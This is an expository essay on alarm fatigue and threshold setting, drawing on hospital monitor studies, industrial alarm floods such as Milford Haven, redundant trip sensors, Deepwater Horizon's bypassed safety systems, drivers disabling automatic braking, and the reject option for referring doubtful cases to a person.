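People adjust their response to an alarm according to how often it has been real. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from the 1990s in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or respond more slowly, when many were false. In one version of this, which psychologists call **probability matching**, a person responds to about 30% of alarms if 30% of them are real.

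Matching is a poor policy if all the alarms sound alike. If a missed emergency is 99 times as bad as a wasted trip to the bedside, a nurse should go whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1%. A nurse whose alarms are right 30% of the time should therefore answer every one. If she matched that rate by answering three in ten at random, she would miss 70% of the emergencies that the monitor detected.

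On a real ward, though, the nurse usually has more information than the monitor's alarm gives her. She may know that a doctor is already in the room, or that a particular child sets off the monitor at every feed. It is sensible for her to skip those alarms, and in doing so she acts as a second detector with better information. An observer who only times responses can't distinguish this good judgement from alarm fatigue, because nobody comes in either case. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue unless the study also shows that the response gets worse with exposure, or that staff ignored alarms that mattered.

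### Trusting the alarm and trusting its silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways of depending on an alarm. **Compliance** means acting when the alarm sounds, and **reliance** means assuming nothing is wrong while it is silent, for example by doing other work instead of checking the patient.

In principle, compliance should depend on the alarm's precision, and reliance should depend on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alarms would then damage compliance, and misses would damage reliance. This would give a designer some excuse for a low threshold, because nurses may grow tired of the noise but could still safely look away when the monitor is quiet.

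Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students kept a joystick on a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no help. The others had a voice alert of one of three kinds:

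- a perfect alert;
- an alert that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one;
- an alert that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The alert with false alarms hurt students' performance the most, even though it caught every failure. Students who used it had a d′ of 2.04 at telling failures from normal readings, compared with 2.61 for those whose alert missed failures and 3.03 for those with no alert. They accepted 93% of its true alerts and 35% of its false ones.

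False alarms also hurt reliance. The alert that gave false alarms never missed a problem, so students could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But they followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alert even before any alert sounded, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Misses seemed to hurt only reliance, since students with the miss-prone alert still accepted all its alerts.

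The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group. Each faulty alert made only one kind of error, while real monitors make both, and failures were far more common than emergencies are on a ward. The results can't show how much a given number of false alarms matters in a hospital, but they do weaken the argument for a low threshold, because people who have heard many false alarms may also stop trusting a monitor when it is silent.

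### Why a lower threshold can help fewer patients

The formula for the best threshold assumes that a hit leads to action. When a person has to respond, it only does so some of the time:

share of emergencies that get help = hit rate × chance that someone responds

Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate but also lowers precision. If people respond to fewer alarms when precision falls, the share of real events that are both detected and responded to can go down.

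In a hypothetical example, a monitor with d′ = 2 assesses 1,000 suspicious episodes, of which 100 are emergencies. On the first ward, the share of alarms nurses answer equals the alarms' precision, so when 37% of alarms are real, they answer 37% of alarms. On the second, they always answer half the alarms and answer the other half at a rate equal to the precision.

| Criterion c | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Precision | Emergencies answered, full matching | Emergencies answered, half matching |
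|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 98 | 450 | 18% | 17 | 58 |
| 0 | 84 | 143 | 37% | 31 | 58 |
| +0.5 | 69 | 60 | 53% | 37 | 53 |
| +1 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 35 | 43 |

With full matching, lowering the criterion from +0.5 to −1 lets the monitor detect 29 more emergencies, but the nurses answer 20 fewer. With half matching, lowering it from +1 to 0 is clearly worthwhile, but lowering it further to −1 adds about 300 false alarms without helping any more patients. If nurses answered every alarm, the lowest threshold in the table would help the most patients.

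The best threshold for an alarm therefore depends on how steeply the chance of a response falls as alarms become less reliable. Moving c from 0 to −1 raises the hit rate by 16%, so the change does harm if it reduces the chance of a response by more than about 14%. The size of that reduction can only be found by observing people at work.

### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) reported the best-known count of hospital alarms in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. They recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms across 77 beds and 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes at each bed.

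Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms against other signals from the same patient, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8% of them to be false. Movement as harmless as brushing one's teeth can set off an alarm for a lethal rhythm. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 93% were for episodes too short to treat, leaving about 12 that could have needed treatment.

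Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. By default, the monitors warned of a heart rate above 150, but the hospital had lowered this to 130. It had also set audible alarms for atrial fibrillation and pauses in the heartbeat, which by default triggered only a silent message. Whoever made these changes probably saw each one as a precaution.

Hospitals still produce large numbers of alarms. Klopfenstein and colleagues collected about 13.5 million from intensive care units at a Berlin university hospital between August 2019 and June 2021, although only one unit had complete records for the whole period. They cite studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. Such counts show that nurses could become fatigued, but to find out whether they do, researchers have to measure what happens after an alarm sounds.

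### Filming the nurses

Bonafide and colleagues put cameras in the rooms of 40 patients at a children's hospital, half in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the door or window. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table gives response times in minutes from their statistical model.

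| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

On the ward, the unmodelled response times show a less consistent pattern. The median was 9.8 minutes after few alarms, 11.6 after more and 8.3 after the most. But the slowest responses took longer after many alarms. Nurses answered 90% of alarms within 25 minutes when there had been few earlier alarms, and within 64 minutes when there had been 80 or more.

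This is consistent with alarm fatigue, but also with other explanations. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) points out that alarms from several patients often sound at once, forcing nurses to choose between them. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because a loose sensor will keep setting off alarms while the nurse is busy elsewhere.

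The same hospital's researchers then did a larger study, with 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, and this time they adjusted for such factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. Other things did:

| Circumstance | Response time, minutes | Comparison | Response time, minutes |
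|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal arrhythmia | 1.2 | Other alarms | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 |
| Earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | None did | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |

Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, about 0.4%, were actionable. Nurses responded to those 50 in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* They would have ignored nearly all the alarms if they had matched their response rate to the share that were actionable. Bonafide thinks the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

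The definition of an actionable alarm may explain part of that speed. The 2015 study counted an alarm as actionable if it led to an intervention or should have. If the larger study used the same rule, a nurse who arrived quickly was more likely to intervene before the child recovered unaided, which made the alarm more likely to count as actionable. Still, an average response time of under a minute, compared with about ten minutes for the typical alarm, is hard to explain unless the nurses could distinguish many of the important alarms from the rest.

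The larger study deserves more weight because it could adjust for more factors. It casts doubt on a short-term effect, in which two noisy hours slow the next response. A long-term effect remains possible, since most of these nurses had worked among unreliable alarms for years. New nurses responded about twice as fast as experienced ones, which could mean that experience makes nurses less responsive to alarms or that it improves their judgement.

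### Three Swedish emergency departments

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) draws on a much larger record of behaviour, 396,011 alarms from the monitor logs of three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. The two busier departments had an alarm every 30 seconds on average, or 17 to 18 an hour for each nurse. About 340,000 of the alarms were for technical problems such as a loose electrode. The other 56,000 or so were clinical, mostly for low oxygen or an abnormal heart rate, rhythm or blood pressure.

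The logs also record when someone pressed the button to confirm each alarm. The median time to confirmation was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms, such as those for a stopped heart, and 132 seconds for less severe clinical alarms. A quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes.

People should take longer to confirm alarms in busy hours if frequent alarms wear them down. They did, but only slightly. The median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 for less severe ones. In a department that already has 120 alarms an hour, another 100 would add less than a second to the 11-second median for severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the 132-second median for less severe ones.

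These results are evidence against the simplest account of alarm fatigue, in which noise makes staff slow to respond to everything. Staff kept answering severe alarms quickly and let the others wait a little longer, which is roughly what overloaded staff should do. In the half-matching illustration above, the response fell by 14% between c = 0 and c = −1. The Swedish figures for severe alarms show no sign of a fall that large, but the logs record response times, not the share of real emergencies that staff missed.

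The study has limitations that could have hidden a larger effect. The researchers couldn't separate true alarms from false ones, so they tested how staff responded to the number of alarms rather than to their precision, which the theory of probability matching concerns. Hours with more alarms also had more staff to answer them. And staff may have pressed the button to stop the noise, without assessing the patient.

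Like the filmed study, it compares busier and quieter periods among people who were all used to frequent alarms, so it can't show how they would have responded in a department where alarms were rare and usually right.

The researchers also interviewed 20 members of staff. A nurse with eight years' experience compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf". Some of her colleagues thought frequent alarms delayed responses to clinical alarms, while others believed staff still reacted quickly to severe ones. The logs mostly support the second view. Staff also wanted to adapt thresholds to individual patients, but said this rarely happened.

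### Changing the limits

If nonactionable alarms cause fatigue, removing them should improve how staff respond to alarms. Hospitals can remove some of them. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adjusting thresholds and preparing the skin under the electrodes cut heart-related alarms by 9 to 50%. In a 2019 study by Lewis and Oster, alarms fell 31% with CEASE, a package of measures that includes daily electrode changes and alarm limits set for each patient.

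Delays are another option, as in automatic braking. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for several kinds of alarm, and the short-lived tachycardias in their data suggest that waiting would eliminate many alarms. But they only counted alarms and did not test how delays would affect patients who needed immediate help.

It is much less clear that fewer alarms lead to a better response. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, followed two intensive care units at an Israeli hospital that trained nurses to set the alarm limits, a job previously reserved for doctors. Before and after the change, observers recorded whether anyone reacted to monitor alarms, even by looking up. In the children's unit, the share that got a reaction went from 65% to 69%, a difference well within chance. In the adult unit it fell from 64% to 45%, which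 was statistically significant. (The paper's abstract gives the adult rate as unchanged at 50%, but its table of results shows the fall.)

The number of alarms doesn't explain this pattern. Monitor alarms with nobody at the bedside fell from 9 to 6.5 per half-hour session in the adult unit, but rose from about 8 to 17 in the children's unit. If fewer alarms meant less fatigue, the adult unit should have been the one to improve. However, the samples were small, and many other things may have changed in the year and a half or so between the two sets of observations.

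A reminder for nurses in Istanbul seems to have sped up their responses to alarms without removing many of the alarms. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 115 nurses in which one intensive care unit had a laminated checklist under every monitor for 15 days, while three other units carried on as usual. In the unit with the checklist, the average response time fell from 43 to 35 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 36 to 30 for medium ones and from 13 to 10 for critical ones. Repeated alarms fell by only 8 to 10%.

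This result also needs some caution. The researchers assigned whole units, not at random, and the nurses knew they were being observed. The comparison units had no critical alarms on the days observed. Their average response to medium-priority alarms was 56.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 24.6, both before and after, and such exact agreement between two separate days of observation is odd.

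*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports a modest gain from training, which again changed the staff's behaviour and not the detector. Nurses dealt effectively with 39% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and 47% afterwards, where "effectively" meant that a nurse checked the alarm and then dealt with its cause or told a doctor.

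Klopfenstein and colleagues conclude that nobody knows whether cutting nonactionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue. The studies from Israel and Istanbul don't answer this question, because neither isolates the effect of having fewer alarms. They also didn't measure patient outcomes.

### What nurses report

The claim that alarms wear nurses down rests mainly on questionnaires. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, surveyed 70 nurses in Munich. On a scale from 0 (no fatigue) to 36, the average was 17.7, which the researchers call moderate to high. About two-thirds of the nurses agreed that alarms were too frequent on their ward. Fatigue did not differ significantly with experience or working hours, but only six of the nurses with a complete score had a year's experience or less, so the survey could easily have missed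 a difference.

No questionnaire is the accepted measure of alarm fatigue. This one asks about things like headaches, concentration and whether colleagues respond quickly. These matter in their own right, since a noisy ward can be a miserable place to work and to be ill, but they don't show whether a nurse takes longer to reach a patient.

Staff's survey answers can also differ from their behaviour. In the Israeli adult unit, 67% of nurses described themselves as more attentive to alarms after the change, but observers found that the share of monitor alarms that staff reacted to fell by almost a third. The share of staff who agreed that they sometimes didn't hear alarms at all rose from 5% to 21%. Ron and colleagues suggest that the training may have made staff more aware of a problem they already had, but with 21 answers before and 14 after, it is hard to tell.

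There is good evidence that many nurses find alarms exhausting, but weaker evidence from measured behaviour that false alarms slow them down. The small filmed study found a strong relationship, the larger one found none over the same two-hour period, and the Swedish logs show a small effect, mostly for less severe alarms. The laboratory evidence is clearer, but it comes from students watching a gauge, who don't have a nurse's knowledge of the patient.

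### Deaths

In 2010 a patient at an American hospital died after a cardiac arrest. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate beforehand, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote federal investigators, who concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) collects the national figures. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related incidents from 2009 to 2012, 80 of them fatal.

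"Alarm-related" covers much more than fatigue, though. A patient may die because a battery ran out, a lead was in the wrong place or a message never reached the right person, and raising the threshold would not prevent such deaths. Shah and Senapati cite an analysis in which human errors of this kind made up 47% of reported monitoring incidents. But hospitals probably don't report every death in which staff ignored an alarm, so the number of deaths from alarm fatigue could be well below these counts or above them.

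Alarm fatigue has probably killed people, but no one knows how many, or how many of those deaths a higher threshold would prevent. None of the monitor studies described here randomly assigned alarm settings and counted deaths, as MADIT-RIT did for defibrillators.

A trial would also have to count the patients harmed because no alarm sounded. Shah and Senapati warn that customised limits can lead to too few alarms and missed emergencies. A hospital that raises its limits without checking for this could have calmer wards and better questionnaire scores while more patients deteriorate unnoticed.

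## Alarm floods and automatic shutdown in industry

A refinery's sensors are spread over equipment connected by pipes, so a single fault can set off a long series of alarms. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues simulated a column that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones, with alarms on eight of its measurements. When one pump weakened, all eight alarms went off in turn. The top of the column overheated, a drum overfilled, the heat spread down the column, the liquid at the bottom ran low, and finally the pressure rose. All eight alarms were correct, so better sensors would not have prevented any of them.

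An **alarm flood** is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, defines a flood as starting when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. Unlike alarm fatigue, which comes from past alarms that needed no action, a flood can overwhelm operators even when every alarm is real and they trust them all.

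### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Lightning started a fire that shut down one unit, and by the end of the morning only the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was still running in its part of the plant. An explosion occurred about five hours after the disruption began.

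The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that flammable liquid was flowing continuously into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. When the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries waste gas away for burning. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded after reaching an ignition source 110 metres away. Adhitya and colleagues put the damage at £48 million and report 26 injuries, all minor.

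In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, the two operators on duty received 275 alarms, or one every 2.3 seconds. If they had divided the alarms equally, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and respond to an alarm. HSE found that the number of alarms made the operators less effective, and that the screens gave no overview of the process. An overview might have let them compare the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it and notice that the vessel was filling up.

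Stricter alarm thresholds would have given the operators more time to think, but the screen would still have shown the valve as open. Similarly, in the experiment by Adhitya and colleagues, some participants were warned of alarms shortly before they were due, roughly as a lower threshold would do. They diagnosed the fault faster, but not more accurately. Participants could not distinguish two of the six faults, a loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser, because no sensor measured the flow of cooling water.

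HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had to decide whether to shut it down while the alarms were coming in and with false information about the valve.

### Where the alarm limits come from

Three documents set the usual limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users. ISA-18.2 is a 2009 standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is a later international standard based on both. The IChemE Safety Centre combines their figures as follows.

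| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | about 2 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | up to 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | up to 2.5% | over 2.5% |

The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading return to normal. The target of limiting floods to 1% of the time still allows 88 hours of flooding a year.

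These figures rest on less evidence than their place in international standards might suggest. In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), the engineer David Strobhar says that the EEMUA targets came mostly from consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 essentially adopted the same numbers. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces a similar history for another EEMUA target. A 1997 report for HSE proposed a score for how useful operators find their alarms, and called its weightings "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA 191 suggested a target for the score without repeating that warning. By the third edition, in 2013, the target had become a recommendation and the remaining caveats were gone.

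Atkinson then tested the questionnaire behind the score. Thirteen qualified operators went through the same simulated emergency and sorted 28 alarms into five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". For one alarm, five said it required action, three said it required a check, four merely noted it and one called it a nuisance. The operators' agreement was 0.175 on a scale from 0 (no reliability) to 1 (perfect agreement), and a second exercise with six operators gave 0.196. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. If trained people disagree this much about which alarms need action, a plant can't reliably say what share of its alarms are false, and a threshold based on that share will depend on which operators the engineers asked.

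### Experiments on a pipeline simulator

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of oil companies and control-system suppliers, paid for an experiment at Louisiana State University to find out how many alarms people can handle. More than 30 students trained on a pipeline simulator and then responded to alarms that arrived at five rates. The researchers measured how long the students took to acknowledge each alarm and to start correcting the problem, and how often they responded correctly.

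Performance was almost the same at the four lowest rates, from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse at 20. At 20 alarms, students did about 40% better when the alarms were grouped by priority than when they were listed in chronological order. Strobhar notes that operators often prefer the chronological list, and that designers tend to give them what they prefer.

A journal paper on the work, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (2015), recommends a maximum of one alarm a minute, the same as the limit for a flood. The experiment therefore supports the peak limit reasonably well, but it tested no rate between 10 and 20, so the students' performance could have started to drop anywhere in that range.

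Strobhar thinks the results contradict EEMUA's view that ten alarms every ten minutes is "very likely to be unacceptable". That conclusion goes too far if the rate is a long-term average rather than a short burst. Over a 12-hour shift, it comes to 720 alarms, compared with 72 at the recommended average. The experiment can't show how well an operator is still paying attention by the six-hundredth alarm. The consortium's members would also save money if looser limits turned out to be safe, which is a reason for someone else to replicate the experiment.

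A second study tested professional operators with up to 30 alarms in ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing's *How many alarms can an operator handle?* (2011), the professionals faced fewer top-priority alarms at that rate than the students had faced at ten alarms in ten minutes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether professionals cope better, but it does suggest that a limit on the total number of alarms is too crude. The standards recommend that only about 5% of alarms have high priority, so 30 alarms would include one or two of these, which is a very different job from handling 30 urgent alarms.

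None of these disputes changes the conclusion about Milford Haven, where each operator received alarms at a rate of about 128 per ten minutes, more than six times the rate at which the students began to struggle.

### Alarm limits and trip limits

A **trip** is an automatic shutdown that starts when a measurement passes a set limit, whether or not an operator has responded to the alarm. The same measurement usually has both an alarm limit, which alerts the operator, and a trip limit, which is further from normal operation.

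Suppose a tank overflows at 100% and a fault makes its level rise by one percentage point a minute. The automatic system needs a minute to stop the flow, and the engineers set the trip at 95% to leave a margin for sensor error. If an operator needs ten minutes to find and correct the fault before the trip, the alarm has to sound at 85% or lower. The level never goes above 75% in normal operation, so an alarm set between 75% and 85% would seldom sound needlessly.

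If the fault could fill the tank three times as fast, the alarm would have to sound at 65% full, within the normal range, and it would go off constantly. No setting would give the operator enough time to respond without frequent false alarms. The engineers would have to slow the filling, use a larger tank or rely on the automatic shutdown instead of the operator.

Atkinson says safety studies commonly assume, with no real justification, that operators fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten. Suppose the fault occurs once a year and the trip fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years if the operator fails one time in ten, but about once in 110 years if an alarm flood makes the operator fail nine times in ten. The one-in-ten assumption is least likely to hold during a serious fault, because the fault also causes the flood.

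### Two sensors out of three

A trip that depends on a single sensor will shut down the plant whenever that sensor wrongly reads high, and will do nothing if the sensor is stuck at a normal reading. Engineers therefore often install several sensors and trip the plant only when a set number of them read high.

Suppose each sensor sends a false trip signal once every ten years, and staff repair the sensor within a day. Each sensor also fails to respond to 2% of real hazards, and the sensors fail independently.

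| Sensors needed for a trip | False trips | Real hazards without a trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | once in 10 years | 2% |
| 1 of 2 | once in 5 years | 0.04% |
| 2 of 2 | once in about 18,000 years | 4% |
| 2 of 3 | once in about 6,000 years | 0.12% |

In the two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant misses a hazard only if at least two sensors fail, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

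A false trip requires a second sensor to give a false signal before staff have repaired the first sensor. The three sensors together produce 0.3 false signals a year, and the chance that one of the other two also gives a false signal within a day is 2 × 0.1/365. Multiplying these gives 0.00016 false trips a year.

Compared with a single sensor, the one-out-of-two rule works like a lower threshold, with fewer misses and more false trips, and the two-out-of-two rule works like a higher one. Two out of three reduces both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. This is like raising d′, because the third sensor adds evidence. One out of two can still be the better choice if a miss is harmful enough. For example, if a real hazard arises once in ten years, one out of two has the lower expected harm when a miss is more than about 2,500 times as harmful as a false trip.

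The table overstates the benefit of using several sensors, because sensors of the same type often fail together. The same deposit can clog all three, or the same technician can miscalibrate them. If 5% of failures affect every sensor at once, the two-out-of-three rule gives a false trip about once in 190 years and misses 0.2% of hazards. That is still much better than one sensor, but adding a fourth of the same type would hardly help.

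Protective devices can also share a weakness even when they don't share a sensor. Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010 after gas surged up from the well, and 11 people died. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes three devices that were supposed to stop each diesel engine, at 13%, 15% and 18% above normal speed. The third was purely mechanical and independent of the other two.

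Only the device set at 13% would automatically cut off the engine's air as well as its fuel. An engine that sucks in flammable gas can keep running on it after its fuel supply stops, so the rig had one automatic layer of protection against that danger instead of three. Crew members heard the engines speed up before the explosions. The engines sank with the rig, so investigators could not determine why the devices hadn't stopped them.

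### When the shutdown is dangerous

A false trip can create hazards as well as stop production. Restarting a plant has its own dangers. The 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery happened while operators were starting up a unit after maintenance. A trip may also remove something that other safety systems need.

According to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012), 13 of the 27 combustible-gas detectors on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig triggered automatic responses, such as cutting power to the affected area. The detectors in the engine-room air inlets only raised an alarm, and a crew member was supposed to confirm that the gas was real before shutting anything down. The engines powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well, so stopping them could have let the rig drift and damage the pipe connecting it to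 the seabed.

The serious consequences of a false shutdown are a good reason for a stricter threshold, but a weaker reason for having no automatic shutdown at all, because better evidence could have made false shutdowns rarer. The rig was designed with only one combustible-gas detector at each location, so the system couldn't require several detectors at an inlet to agree before a shutdown.

On the night of the explosion, several gas alarms reached the bridge. The officer on watch could have shut down the engines from there, but she had no training or procedure for doing so, and nobody shut them down. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. A shutdown probably wouldn't have saved the rig, since the first explosion was on the drill floor and the two academies judged ignition "all but inevitable" once so much gas had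 escaped.

### From alarm fatigue to autonomous action

Alarm fatigue seems like a good argument for letting detectors act by themselves. People respond less reliably after many false alarms, but a machine responds to the thousandth alarm as it did to the first. Removing the person should therefore prevent alarm fatigue, and might even allow a lower threshold, because there would be no operator to lose trust in the system.

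Alarm floods are a better argument for automation than the claim that false alarms wear people down, which is plausible but has only mixed support from the behaviour of hospital staff. Even rested operators who trust their alarms can fail to handle one every few seconds, while an automatic trip can respond to any number of measurements at once.

Operators can still turn off an automatic shutdown system. A false shutdown annoys them more than a false alarm, because they have to restart the equipment as well as silence a buzzer. Disabling the system is also worse than ignoring some alarms, because a tired operator who answers half the alarms still catches half of the emergencies, while a bypassed shutdown system catches none until somebody restores it.

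According to testimony, this happened to an automatic system on Deepwater Horizon. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the set of valves that seals the well, stood in a cabin on the drill floor. The panel kept its air at a higher pressure than its surroundings so that flammable gas couldn't reach the electrical parts. If someone opened the panel's doors and the pressure dropped, the power cut off automatically, so each false trip disabled the controls for the well's main safety device until the crew cleared and restarted the panel.

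The Coast Guard found that the crew kept the cut-off permanently bypassed to avoid such shutdowns. The chief electrician testified that a colleague had said the bypass was five years old and the company's other rigs did the same. No one has shown that the panel ignited the gas. The crew's reasoning is still easy to understand, because they could see the disruption from every false trip, while the bypass did no harm until there was gas in the cabin.

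The rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, told investigators that it was standard practice to set some detectors to "inhibited", which meant they would still report gas or fire to the control panel but no alarm would sound. His superiors told him this was done because false alarms would wake the crew in the middle of the night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010). He had complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

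Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company released crew statements about hearing alarms and part of an April 2010 inspection that found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced. The Coast Guard still concluded that some detectors were bypassed or not working at the time of the explosions.

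Inhibition probably didn't delay the general alarm that night, because the system never sounded that alarm automatically and the bridge did receive gas warnings. Procedure required the crew to sound it once two gas detectors had gone off, but they didn't do so then. Atkinson writes that nobody ever sounded it, while the two academies say an officer did so by hand after two explosions. The testimony is better evidence of how a crew adapts to false alarms over months than of what caused the deaths.

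A disabled system can also mislead people who don't know it is disabled. An audit for BP in September 2009 found that the panel in the driller's cabin showed the fire and gas system as inoperable because of faults and overrides. The driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know this, and could have taken the lack of an alarm to mean there was no gas.

The two academies recommend that only a senior officer be able to approve inhibiting an alarm. They also want the rig to seal the well, disconnect from it and sound the general alarm automatically if a warning of lost well control is inhibited or goes unanswered for too long. This would protect the crew from an ignored warning, but an unnecessary disconnection would be far more disruptive than waking people at 3 a.m. Unless false warnings were very rare, the crew would have a stronger motive than before to bypass the system.

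### Drivers and the off switch

Millions of people can disable automatic braking, a system that acts by itself, and estimates of how many do vary widely. CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems study shows* reports that 34% of British drivers and 16% of Australian drivers admitted to turning off automatic emergency braking. In a survey by the British road-safety charity Brake, 35% had switched off at least one safety feature. Suncorp Group's *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their safety features* puts the Australian figure at one in five, also for safety features in general.

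Inspections of actual cars are more reassuring. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports on a check of nearly 2,400 cars that owners had brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C. Front crash prevention (automatic braking or a collision warning) was on in 96% of them, up from 93% eight years earlier.

The surveys and inspections measure different things. Someone who once turned off the braking for a few minutes can truthfully say yes in a survey and still arrive at the dealership with it on. They also cover different countries and cars. The inspections are better evidence of how many cars are unprotected at any moment, but they don't show that 96% of drivers are content, because many of the newer cars don't let the driver turn the feature off.

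The design of a system affects whether drivers leave it on. The share of lane-keeping systems left on rose from 51% to 87% over the same eight years. IIHS attributes the rise to growing acceptance, controls that are harder to reach, and less irritating alerts, such as a vibrating seat instead of a beep. Visual speeding warnings were switched on in 71% of the cars, but audible ones in only 14%.

A manufacturer that wants to protect the most people has to consider how the threshold affects the number of drivers who switch the system off. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, says that a car set to intervene sooner is more insurable "but also more annoying to drive". A braking system whose detector has d′ = 2 catches 84% of hazards at the neutral threshold. If 96% of drivers leave it on, it catches 81% of hazards across all cars. Lowering the threshold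 to a criterion of −1 means the system catches 98% of hazards when it is on, but it protects fewer people overall if more than about 18% of drivers then switch it off.

Removing the switch, as NHTSA's braking standard in effect requires, prevents that loss but does nothing about the false braking itself.

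## Putting a person between the detection and the action

If the system has to ask someone before it acts, that person can reject a single false alarm and leave the detector running, whereas an off switch rejects all of the detector's decisions at once. But each question takes time and attention, and some cases are too clear or too urgent to ask about.

### Ignore, ask or act

In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed machines that read printed characters and could leave doubtful ones for a person. This **reject option** adds a third choice to the cost rule, which is to ask a person. As before, p is the probability of a hazard, C_M is the cost of a miss and C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. The cost of asking is q, and we assume for now that the person answers at once and is always right.

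| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore | p × C_M |
| Ask | q |
| Act | (1 − p) × C_FA |

Asking costs less than ignoring when p is above q/C_M, and less than acting when p is below 1 − q/C_FA. The system should therefore ask when

q/C_M < p < 1 − q/C_FA

If q is 1, C_FA is 10 and C_M is 1,000, the system should ignore anything below 0.1%, act on anything above 90%, and ask a person about anything in between. Without a person to ask, it would use a single threshold of about 1%. The person therefore reviews some cases the system would have ignored and most of the cases it would have acted on.

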